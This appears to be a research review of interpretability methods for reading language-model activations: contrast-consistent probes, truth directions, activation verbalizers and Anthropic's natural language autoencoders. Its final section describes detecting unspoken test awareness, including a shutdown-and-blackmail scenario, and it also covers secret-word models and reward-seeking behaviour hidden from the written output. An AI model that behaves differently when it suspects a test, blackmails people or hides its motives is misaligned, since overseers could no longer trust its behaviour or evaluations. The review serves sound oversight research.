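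In the second, more realistic experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla, while a model trained to follow instructions needed about five. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might detect only whether the last word of the prompt matches the word Alice used, not her opinion.

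In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of other texts correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. It never gave her answer to the question at hand. Nearly half of the CCS probes answered as Alice would, wrong about companies and right about most other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct answers. This result is less certain than the first two because a later attempt to reproduce it on three other models failed.

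Stricter logical rules might not solve the problem shown by the experiments with Alice, because a character's opinions can be as consistent as the model's own. Representing the opinions of many people would also help a model predict internet text. Burns had suggested that there would be few enough of these truth-like features for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, including the views of political groups, cultures and famous people. CCS often works when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs, but without labels a user can't easily tell whether it is.

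### Removing distractions by clustering

"Banana" doesn't cancel out, even though it appears in both texts of a pair, because the model may represent the answer slightly differently when the word is present. Suppose that, along some direction, the "positive" and "negative" states differ by 5 in Banana prompts and by 3 in Shed prompts. Normalization removes the average difference of 4, which leaves a difference of +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed. This remainder has opposite signs in the two texts of each pair, just as truth does.

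Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, generalize this explanation and propose a remedy. They first average the two states of each pair. The average should cancel anything that is opposite in the two texts, including truth, and keep what the texts share, such as an added word. They then group the pairs by these averages and normalize each group separately. In the example, this removes 5 from the Banana prompts and 3 from the Shed prompts, so nothing is left to mislead the probe.

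The table shows their results on film reviews with Mistral 7B. A probe trained with labels reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion.

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalization | Cluster normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% |

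Cluster normalization clearly helps with irrelevant words. The evidence is weaker for opinions, where it helped only one of the two methods. Normalization also didn't make the probes less sensitive to the prompt. On a set of tricky claims, CCS scored 65% with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt introduced a careful professor. These results were about the same without clustering. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method can't separate what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

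### Harder tests in 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026) that the usual test data make label-free methods look better than they are. In those data, truth is often the most prominent feature, half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties, then tested CCS, principal components and several ways of prompting the model, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested an "easy-to-hard" probe, trained with labels on simple number comparisons in the hope that it would work on harder tasks.

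**Prominent features other than truth.** In one test, the model was given a maths problem with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the probe had to identify the correct one. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of the two, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense lowered it by less than 2. Cluster normalization did not help appreciably when the professor's opinion was present.

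Another test used prompts about whether public statements on politics were factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This result is more worrying than the Banana experiment because nobody had added anything to the statements. Real data may contain many such features that the user hasn't thought of.

**Unbalanced data.** If every answer in the training set is correct, the text that affirms the answer is always true. Subtracting the average activation of those texts then removes truth along with the word "true". CCS and principal components got much worse when all the maths solutions were correct. But when all the solutions were incorrect, they did at least as well as on balanced data, although by the same reasoning they should have failed. Cluster normalization could make the problem more common, since even a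 balanced dataset may contain groups in which nearly all the answers are correct.

Canavan and colleagues also tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands, where a realistic training set would contain few or no malicious examples. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so random guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training data were safe, no method that learned from those data scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which wasn't trained on those data, scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they add that results were poor even with balanced data, partly because the probes picked up features such as the length of the answer.

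**Questions without a correct answer.** The third dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as views on gun laws. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to opinions. To measure this, the researchers calculated what share of the total variation in scores came from differences among the maths scores. This share would be 100% if every opinion had the same middling score, and 50% if the opinions were scored just like the maths. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well.

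CCS mostly learned to separate maths from politics. One prompting method, which repeatedly fed the model's own answers back to it as examples, ended up classifying all the liberal opinions as correct. Canavan and colleagues admit that mixing the two subjects is unrealistic and may have encouraged CCS's failure. The mixture is a less plausible explanation for the prompting method's failure.

As remedies, they tried combining CCS with labelled data from the easy task and combining up to 256 probes in the hope that some would track truth. Combined principal components tracked factual accuracy instead of political leaning on the political statements, but they still failed a similar test on offensive comments. No combination worked reliably on all three problems.

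The label-free probes would probably perform worse in practice than they did here. Canavan and colleagues used the correct answers to choose each label-free probe's sign, and they took activations from the layer where CCS had done best on the unmodified maths problems. A user without labels could do neither, and so might not notice that a probe had failed.

### Truth directions that change

Labels alone don't solve the problem, because the direction that separates true from false statements isn't fixed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained labelled probes at every layer of four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on. But between about the fourth and tenth layers, it got negated statements almost exactly backwards, rating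 "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

Results also depended on the task. Probes could read the truth of arithmetic statements only in later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on counting how many of two cities were in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, close to guessing, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question, but it also helped probes trained on arithmetic work on facts.

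*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that models have both a general truth direction and narrower ones for particular domains. This would explain why some probes work on many kinds of statements while others fail on a new kind. Training after the initial text-prediction stage rearranges these directions, and in particular separates lies that flatter the user from other falsehoods. A lie detector trained on many kinds of deception could therefore still miss a new one.

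*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that truth directions can change even within a conversation, and that CCS doesn't avoid this problem. Of 100 CCS probes trained on generic questions, 30 failed to reach 90% accuracy even on such questions with no conversation beforehand. Someone who receives stored hidden states would therefore need to know the layer, and probably the instructions and earlier conversation, before trusting a probe trained elsewhere.

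### Without labels, but not without inputs

CCS needs no labels, but someone has to write the pairs of texts and run them through the model. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) distinguishes the supervision involved in writing the pairs, in calculating the direction and in deciding which end is true. Writing Vicidomini's own pairs, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", requires knowing the right answer, whereas writing a CCS pair requires knowing only that one of the two answers is right. In both cases, the choice of pairs determines what the method searches for.

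The calculation in between really can do without labels. Vicidomini subtracts one state in each pair from the other to get a difference d, and finds the main direction of these differences from the matrix

Σ d dᵀ

Swapping the true and false sentences in a pair changes d to −d, which leaves the product d dᵀ unchanged. For example, (3, 1) and (−3, −1) both give a matrix with the rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). The calculation therefore gives the same direction whichever sentence is labelled true, and it can't show which end of that direction means true.

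Once the model has processed the pairs, a decoder could train a CCS probe without the texts, using only the stored vectors and a record of which vectors form a pair and which came from a Yes text. But an ordinary archive, such as hidden states saved from users' conversations, doesn't contain deliberately matched pairs.

With only such an archive, a decoder could still calculate principal components, sort the vectors into clusters, or train a sparse autoencoder, which is also unsupervised, to get a longer list of directions. But the results would have no labels, so two clear clusters could correspond to true and false statements or to English and French texts.

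Truth may not be the most prominent difference even when the data contain many true and false statements. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs in a small model, the main direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the negation direction but only 0.16 with the general truth direction.

Someone who had found the truth direction would still not know its sign, because a direction and its opposite describe the same line. They could guess the sign by assuming that most of the stored statements are true, but that is already an assumption about the inputs. The test with "and" would require access to the model. Knowing the texts behind a few stored vectors would rule out many wrong names for the direction and might settle its sign, but they would then be using some of the inputs.

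## Patchscopes and LatentQA: does a description say more than the input did?

A verbalizer is a language model that describes a model's activations in words or answers questions about them. A probe detects only the property its maker chose, and CCS returns a direction that someone still has to name, whereas a verbalizer returns a readable sentence. But a language model can write a plausible sentence about almost anything from its own training, so the description may not reflect the activations.

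Suppose a target model has processed "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and a verbalizer reports from the hidden states that Aziz comes from Pakistan. The target may have learned this about Aziz, or the verbalizer may have recovered the name and guessed the country from it. The answer conveys privileged information only in the first case. Privileged information means facts about a model that its activations show and its input does not. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers convey it in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, and found that the verbalizers mostly seemed to be guessing from the input they had recovered.

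### From likely words to sentences

A model normally multiplies only its final hidden state by the matrix W that gives every token a score. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this with a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W h)

The result shows which tokens the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. It is only a list of single tokens, and in early layers it often makes little sense.

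Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, get longer answers by inserting the hidden state into another prompt. For example, they run the model on a text that mentions the United States and save the hidden state at "States". They then run the prompt "The largest city in x", replace the state at "x" with the saved one, and let the model continue. If it writes "New York City", the saved state must have identified the country, because the new prompt doesn't. But, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, the later layers could have supplied the city even if the saved state didn't contain it.

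Patchscopes compared its method with trained linear probes on 12 kinds of fact. The method did significantly better on six and worse on one. It named a company's chief executive 48% of the time, compared with 5% for the probe. Knowledge in the later layers probably explains part of that gap. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe.

Some of the results in Patchscopes do concern the model's processing. The paper decoded the state at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B. The first two layers gave "Country in the United Kingdom", the fourth gave a royal title, and the sixth gave Diana herself. Someone who had only the input couldn't tell at which layer the model combined the words to identify a person.

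Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, insert the hidden state into a request such as "Please repeat the previous message". They also score each word of the description by how much the activation raises its probability:

score = P(word | earlier words, activation) − P(word | earlier words)

If the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may contain only "Mount Everest", and the rest of the description may follow from those words. The score helps to separate what the activation contains from what follows from the words. It wouldn't show that "Pakistan" was a guess about Aziz, though, because the name in the activation prompted that guess and "Pakistan" would therefore score highly.

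### Training a model to answer

A language model's input doesn't normally include hidden states from another prompt, so *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains the verbalizer to interpret them. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a commercial language model first writes control prompts, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, together with questions and answers about them. The target model processes each control prompt, and the verbalizer receives the hidden states from one layer along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The verbalizer is trained to give the right answer. Some examples leave out the hidden states of the instruction, so the verbalizer has to infer the instruction from its effect on the conversation that follows.

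Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task that needs no labels: given up to 20 consecutive hidden states, predict the tokens just before or after them. An activation oracle is a copy of the target with this extra training. Its prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation v, and the program adds v to the placeholder's own state h after rescaling it to the same length:

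h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues first checked whether the usual test questions require activations. They used six kinds of fact from earlier studies of verbalizers, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Each verbalizer was a version of the model whose activations it read, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the input text and the question. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens.

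The second experiment used an inverter trained on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the input from layer 15 activations. An ordinary model then answered questions using only the reconstruction. The table shows averages over the six categories.

| What the answering model received | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| The input text | 64% | 68% |
| Hidden states at all positions (LatentQA) | 64% | 61% |
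| One hidden state (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| Text reconstructed from all positions | 64% | 68% |
| Text reconstructed from one hidden state | 31% | 22% |

Having the activations gave no overall advantage over having the text. But the tie on Llama 3 depends on weighting all categories equally, though they range from 36 to 1,344 questions. If every question counted equally, LatentQA would score about 71% and the text alone about 66%. That gap still wouldn't be good evidence of privileged information, because LatentQA's training also teaches short answers, while the ordinary model sometimes used up its 20 tokens before reaching the answer.

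The Patchscopes figures are less stable. Li and colleagues inserted each state into every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted the question as correct if any attempt succeeded, so Llama 3 had dozens of chances at each question. When they ran the attempts one after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 38% to 49%. Attempts to reproduce LatentQA have also had mixed results. Li and colleagues reused its code with few changes and got results consistent with the original, but *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it from the released code and checkpoint.

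Reconstructions from the states at all positions were nearly perfect, with a BLEU score of 95. With only the last state, the better inverter scored 13. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the structure but names the wrong stadium. The last-state reconstructions were still enough to answer almost a third of the questions. Patchscopes scored about 10% when it was also limited to a single state, from layer 15, and one attempt.

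### Whose knowledge the answer reflects

In the third experiment, Li and colleagues gave the target knowledge that differed from the verbalizer's. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music, and trained target models on 500 biographies and interviews per person. One target learned facts that suited the names, such as that Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan. Another learned the same facts shuffled among the people, so that Aziz was from France. A third learned about people with made-up names from made-up countries. The verbalizers had not been trained on any of these texts. They received the target's hidden states from "My name is" followed by a name, and had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for Mohammad Aziz".

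On Llama 3, LatentQA gave the right country for 72% of people when the facts suited their names, 3% when the facts were shuffled, and none when they were made up. Li and colleagues then compared the answers about the target that had learned the shuffled facts with the original facts, and 94% of the countries matched. The verbalizer kept giving the country that the name suggested, even though the target had learned a different one.

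Patchscopes seemed to do better on the shuffled facts, scoring 24% for sports and 27% for board games. But an ordinary model given the same number of attempts and no activations scored 19% on both, and sports are easier to guess because only a limited number are popular.

Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they taught a verbalizer about the made-up world. It averaged 24% on a target that had also learned about that world and 27% on a target that had not, where a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. Li and colleagues take the 24% to mean that verbalization works when the two models share knowledge. Even this is doubtful, because the score was no lower when the target lacked that knowledge, and each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would often succeed.

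Using a verbalizer from another model family has hardly worked so far, though it might be a good safeguard because its knowledge would differ somewhat from the target's. When Ministral read Llama 3's activations, LatentQA's scores on the six original categories ranged from 0% to 20%, compared with 41% to 84% when Llama 3 read its own. Patchscopes, tested with a single pair of layers, scored at most 14%. Given a fragment about paella and the Balearic Islands, the Ministral verbalizer answered that the dish came from Japan. It did get some information from the activations, since its answers about the style of LatentQA's control prompts were adequate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might help.

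### What follows about verbalizers

Li and colleagues argue that a correct answer is evidence of privileged information only if the verbalizer couldn't have got it from the input and general knowledge. The usual test questions don't meet this condition, since a model given only the text does about as well. The activations also contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to answer from it. When the target model had learned something that the verbalizer hadn't, the answers matched the verbalizer's knowledge. They conclude that high scores on these questions don't show that a verbalizer reveals what the target knows.

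That conclusion is well supported. The second experiment shows that verbalizers could work by reconstructing the text, but not that they actually do. The results also don't show that verbalizers can never convey privileged information, and Li and colleagues don't claim this. They tested two methods on models of about 8 billion parameters, mostly with factual questions.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the hidden states may not have contained the invented facts. The third target could complete sentences such as "x is from" with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute, so the facts were in its weights. But it may not retrieve someone's favourite food while processing "My name is". A linear probe, tested on an enlarged version of the made-up world, got only 18% to 38%. If the facts were missing from the states, the scores of zero are weak evidence about how well a verbalizer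 reads. The 94% is a problem either way, because if the facts were missing, the verbalizer should have given no answer instead of a confident guess.

The experiment also doesn't fit Li and colleagues' own definition. They call information privileged only if prompting the model can't reveal it, but prompting revealed most of these facts.

### Replies and later tests

Karvonen and colleagues responded to an earlier version of the work by building their own set of 100 invented people with shuffled facts. Their oracles, trained only on the original models' activations, answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Untrained versions of the open models scored about 5%. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an attribute, so repeating one popular answer wouldn't explain the 14%. The oracles therefore seem to have read a few facts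 that were in neither the input nor their own weights.

Secret words give clearer evidence. Researchers train a model to hint at a word, such as "moon", without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle found the word 21% of the time in versions of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. But a hint can give the word away to anyone who reads it, so Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, also collected activations while the model wrote uninformative text. An oracle for Qwen3 8B found the word in 93% of cases from hints. On the uninformative text, its results remained strong for models that had learned to cooperate with users but were weaker for models that had learned to refuse.

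Bersia and Gaintseva also found that training an oracle on the target model's activations can make it less accurate. An oracle trained on activations from a model with a particular secret word identified that word in only 35% of cases, compared with 94% for the original oracle. Probes could still detect the word inside the newly trained oracle, so it had learned not to report information that was always present.

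*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an even simpler control, using a verbalizer trained by reconstruction. Three models with different secret words processed the same text, and the verbalizer gave a different answer for each, so it can't have been only recovering the text.

Activation oracles did badly in other controlled tests. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3 32B two versions of each problem, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. The oracle read the model's states over 54 neutral phrases that fitted both versions, such as "That means we only need to". It gave the same verdict on 53 of them whichever version the model was working on, and it never identified the missing fact. The states over such short phrases may differ very little between versions, so this could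 be a failure of the test as well as of the oracle.

They also asked the oracle what Qwen was concealing about politically sensitive events in China. It often gave better answers without activations, because it had the same knowledge as Qwen and its extra training had weakened the censorship. In a conference version, they recommend that every evaluation include a run without activations.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that some of the poor results come from oracles answering "No" to almost everything. On one test of whether a model was deferring to its user, an oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. But 83% of the time, it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a random case of deference than for a random case without it. This doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, who had already used that ranking measure in their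 test of deference and found 60%.

Bauer and colleagues also think LatentQA's questions encourage guessing, since the answers are often hard to find in the activations. They made new questions by splitting a model's written reasoning in two and asking about the second part, given activations from the first. Together with other changes, this raised their overall benchmark score from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The improved oracles still often make up details.

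### When the input is missing

A verbalizer that only matches a text-only model adds almost nothing for a reader who already has the text, but the result is impressive when the reader has only the activations. LatentQA's 64% on Llama 3 means that such a reader lost nothing on average by not having the input. Even one hidden state was enough to answer a fair number of questions correctly. The reader does need a verbalizer made for the same model or a close relative, given how badly Ministral decoded Llama 3's activations, so vectors from an unknown model would be much harder to use.

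Readers without the text are also the most easily misled. An auditor who can see "My name is Mohammad Aziz" will suspect that "Pakistan" came from the name, but an auditor with only the activations might record it as something the target model had learned.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps catch some errors. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each secret word and kept an answer only when at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but left answers for only a fifth of the cases. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, likewise found that agreement among 20 samples was the best guide to whether a free-text answer was right. But this check can miss errors when a verbalizer guesses from a name, because it may well make the same guess every time.

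Repeating the question without the activations wouldn't catch this error either, because the guess depends on the name they contain. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a better check, which turns the activation into text and passes only that text to a separate model to answer the question. The reader can then see what information the answer is based on. If a verbalizer working directly from the activations gives the same answer, it may have used only the information in that text. Someone who has the target's weights can also run the target on the recovered text followed by a question about where Aziz is from, though a model trained to keep a secret might not give the answer.

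## Natural language autoencoders: translating Claude's activations into text

LatentQA and activation oracles learn mostly from questions whose answers researchers already know, which limits them to things somebody thought to ask. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe a method that needs no questions. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain real information about it. Some claims in the description may still be false, so readers need ways to identify them.

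### How the two models learn

The two models form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the intermediate code is a short text instead of a list of numbers. Both models start as copies of the target model, whose activations they will describe.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation in place of one token. It writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only this text. It is a copy of the target that ends at the layer the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns its own hidden state at the last token into the rebuilt activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

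loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description, and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert this error into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)

The vector h̄ is the average activation. If always predicting h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA's FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions could score 0 at best, and a perfect one would score 1.

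An untrained copy of the target responds with nonsense when given a middle-layer activation as input, because it has never received one before. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts cut off at random points and lists the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

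Training then continues without summaries. The reconstructor still learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer outputs whole words, which can't change by a small amount, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller rebuilding errors more likely. This stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

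Nothing in the loss rewards readable text, so the researchers added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model (normally its own earlier version). The warm start also matters, since some early runs without one degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Even with both safeguards, writing quality declined steadily during training.

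Only the second stage of training is unsupervised, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply the term to the method as a whole. In the warm start, the verbalizer learns to imitate the summaries, in which one Claude model guessed from the text what another model would be processing. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. After training, the verbalizer needs only an activation from the right layer of its target model, so someone who has stored activations but no text can use it.

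### What the rebuilding error can miss

Two copies of the same model might develop a private code, for example by using the order of the paragraphs to give the reconstructor information that no human reader would notice. To check for this, the researchers altered the descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilt activations became. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the effect didn't grow during training, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

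Shortening the description to two or three sentences also lowered the FVE substantially, as did rewriting it to remove contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this because both changes remove information. The drop after removing contradictions also suggests that false claims can help the reconstructor, since at least one of two contradictory claims must be false. For example, a description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty still identifies the dynasty. A description can therefore have a good FVE even if many of its details are false.

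A description can also omit a fact that is important to an auditor without increasing the loss much, because the loss depends on the total squared error and the fact may change the activation only slightly. Researchers can't use the FVE to rank NLAs for different models either. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained known facts.

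Scores on those five tests rose during training, though sometimes only a little. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, improved from 83% to 86% on a classification test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with the full text would probably do well on all five. The scores are therefore not evidence of privileged information by the standard Li and colleagues proposed for earlier verbalizers.

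### Changing a model's output by editing a description

A more demanding test is whether a description can be used to change what the target does. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and descriptions of the hidden state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They gave both versions to the reconstructor, calculated the difference Δ between the two rebuilt activations, and added it to the target's hidden state at the line break:

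h_new = h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

The number α sets the strength of the change. At 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole hidden state with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme.

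The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem by using a prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the hidden state at the end of the formula and added the resulting vector at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public API.

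Both experiments are better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer. The vector might shift the model from "rabbit" to "mouse" even if the verbalizer had inferred "rabbit" instead of decoding it from the activation. That inference would be easy because the verbalizer is a copy of Claude and could work out the rhyme once it had recovered the first line.

### Themes, details and repeated claims

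To study confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of activations from ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For one text on Korean historical records, the verbalizer got the general subject right but wrongly claimed that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Most false claims had some connection to the text, but others had none. One description of the rabbit couplet, for example, quoted an invented line about wearing a white jacket.

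The researchers then looked for ways to judge whether a claim is true without seeing the text. They deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in the rebuilding error. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to settle whether a particular claim was true. They also found that a claim about the last token of a text was more likely to be true if it also appeared in descriptions of the nine tokens before it. Repeated claims aren't independent evidence, however, because neighbouring hidden states reflect much of the same context and a verbalizer can easily make the same mistake at several of them.

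The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training even as the FVE rose, so training for longer may not solve the problem. All of these results concern claims about the input text. It is unknown whether themes and repeated claims are equally reliable when they concern the model's own reasoning, because there is no text to check those claims against.

For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions mainly to suggest explanations, which they then test in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. It still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right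 language long before the answer began and hardly ever mentioned another foreign language. The researchers suspected that faulty training examples were the cause, and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

Confirmation from the training data is much stronger evidence than the descriptions alone. The descriptions are also more credible because nobody had asked the verbalizer about Russian. An activation oracle needs a question, and asking whether the model takes the user for a Russian speaker would suggest the answer. When the researchers trained NLA verbalizers to answer questions, simple rewording changed their scores by about 10%, and false answers became harder to recognise.

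### Which checks work without the input

Someone who has the activations but not the text can still use several of these checks.

| Check | Possible without the input? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each claim with the text | No | Whether names, quotations and other details are right |
| Rebuild the activation from the description | Yes | Whether the description as a whole fits the activation |
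| Reword the description and rebuild again | Yes | Whether the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words |
| Delete one claim and rebuild again | Yes | Weak evidence for or against that claim |
| Look for the claim at neighbouring tokens | Yes, if their activations are available in order | Whether the claim is more likely to be true |
| Compare with the features of a sparse autoencoder | Yes, if one with named features exists for that layer | Whether the broad themes have independent support |
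| Edit the description and change the model's output | No, unless the model's earlier keys and values are available | Whether the edited concept affects behaviour |
| Change the prompt and compare descriptions | No | Whether the descriptions change as expected |

The remaining checks are good at detecting a description that is wrong as a whole, but poor at detecting a single wrong name. This is a serious problem for an auditor, who may need to know exactly which person or file a model was dealing with. It matters less to someone who has the target's weights and every hidden state from one layer, because they could use the SIPIT algorithm to recover the prompt token by token and then use all the checks.

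A good rebuilding score also requires a reconstructor suited to the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) used the reconstructor to score descriptions that other software had written for sparse autoencoder features, and the scores were almost always very poor. They describe this work as very unscientific. The feature directions they used weren't ordinary activations, which may explain the poor scores. Lin and Chanin run a public website where anyone can try NLAs for two open models. They have asked researchers to develop tests of NLAs that are reliable and hard to game.

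### Does the model suspect a test?

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves as it would in real use. Recent models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, and they might also suspect this without writing it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

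Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made three kinds of change that should raise or lower its suspicion, and measured whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description at each one. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test, and one positive description was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

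The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% in a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. The rate was under 1% for real conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on their data. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, and both were about designing evaluations.

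**Steering.** The researchers calculated a vector by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a similar prompt that didn't, then added the vector to the model's activations at every layer. Adding it raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate on all six evaluations they tried, including sets of exam questions on which the model never mentioned a test.

**More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them look like real requests. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

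The method flags a transcript if even one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test, so rare errors add up. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The figures of 16% and 26% are well above this, and the low rate in real conversations suggests that such errors are even rarer on ordinary text.

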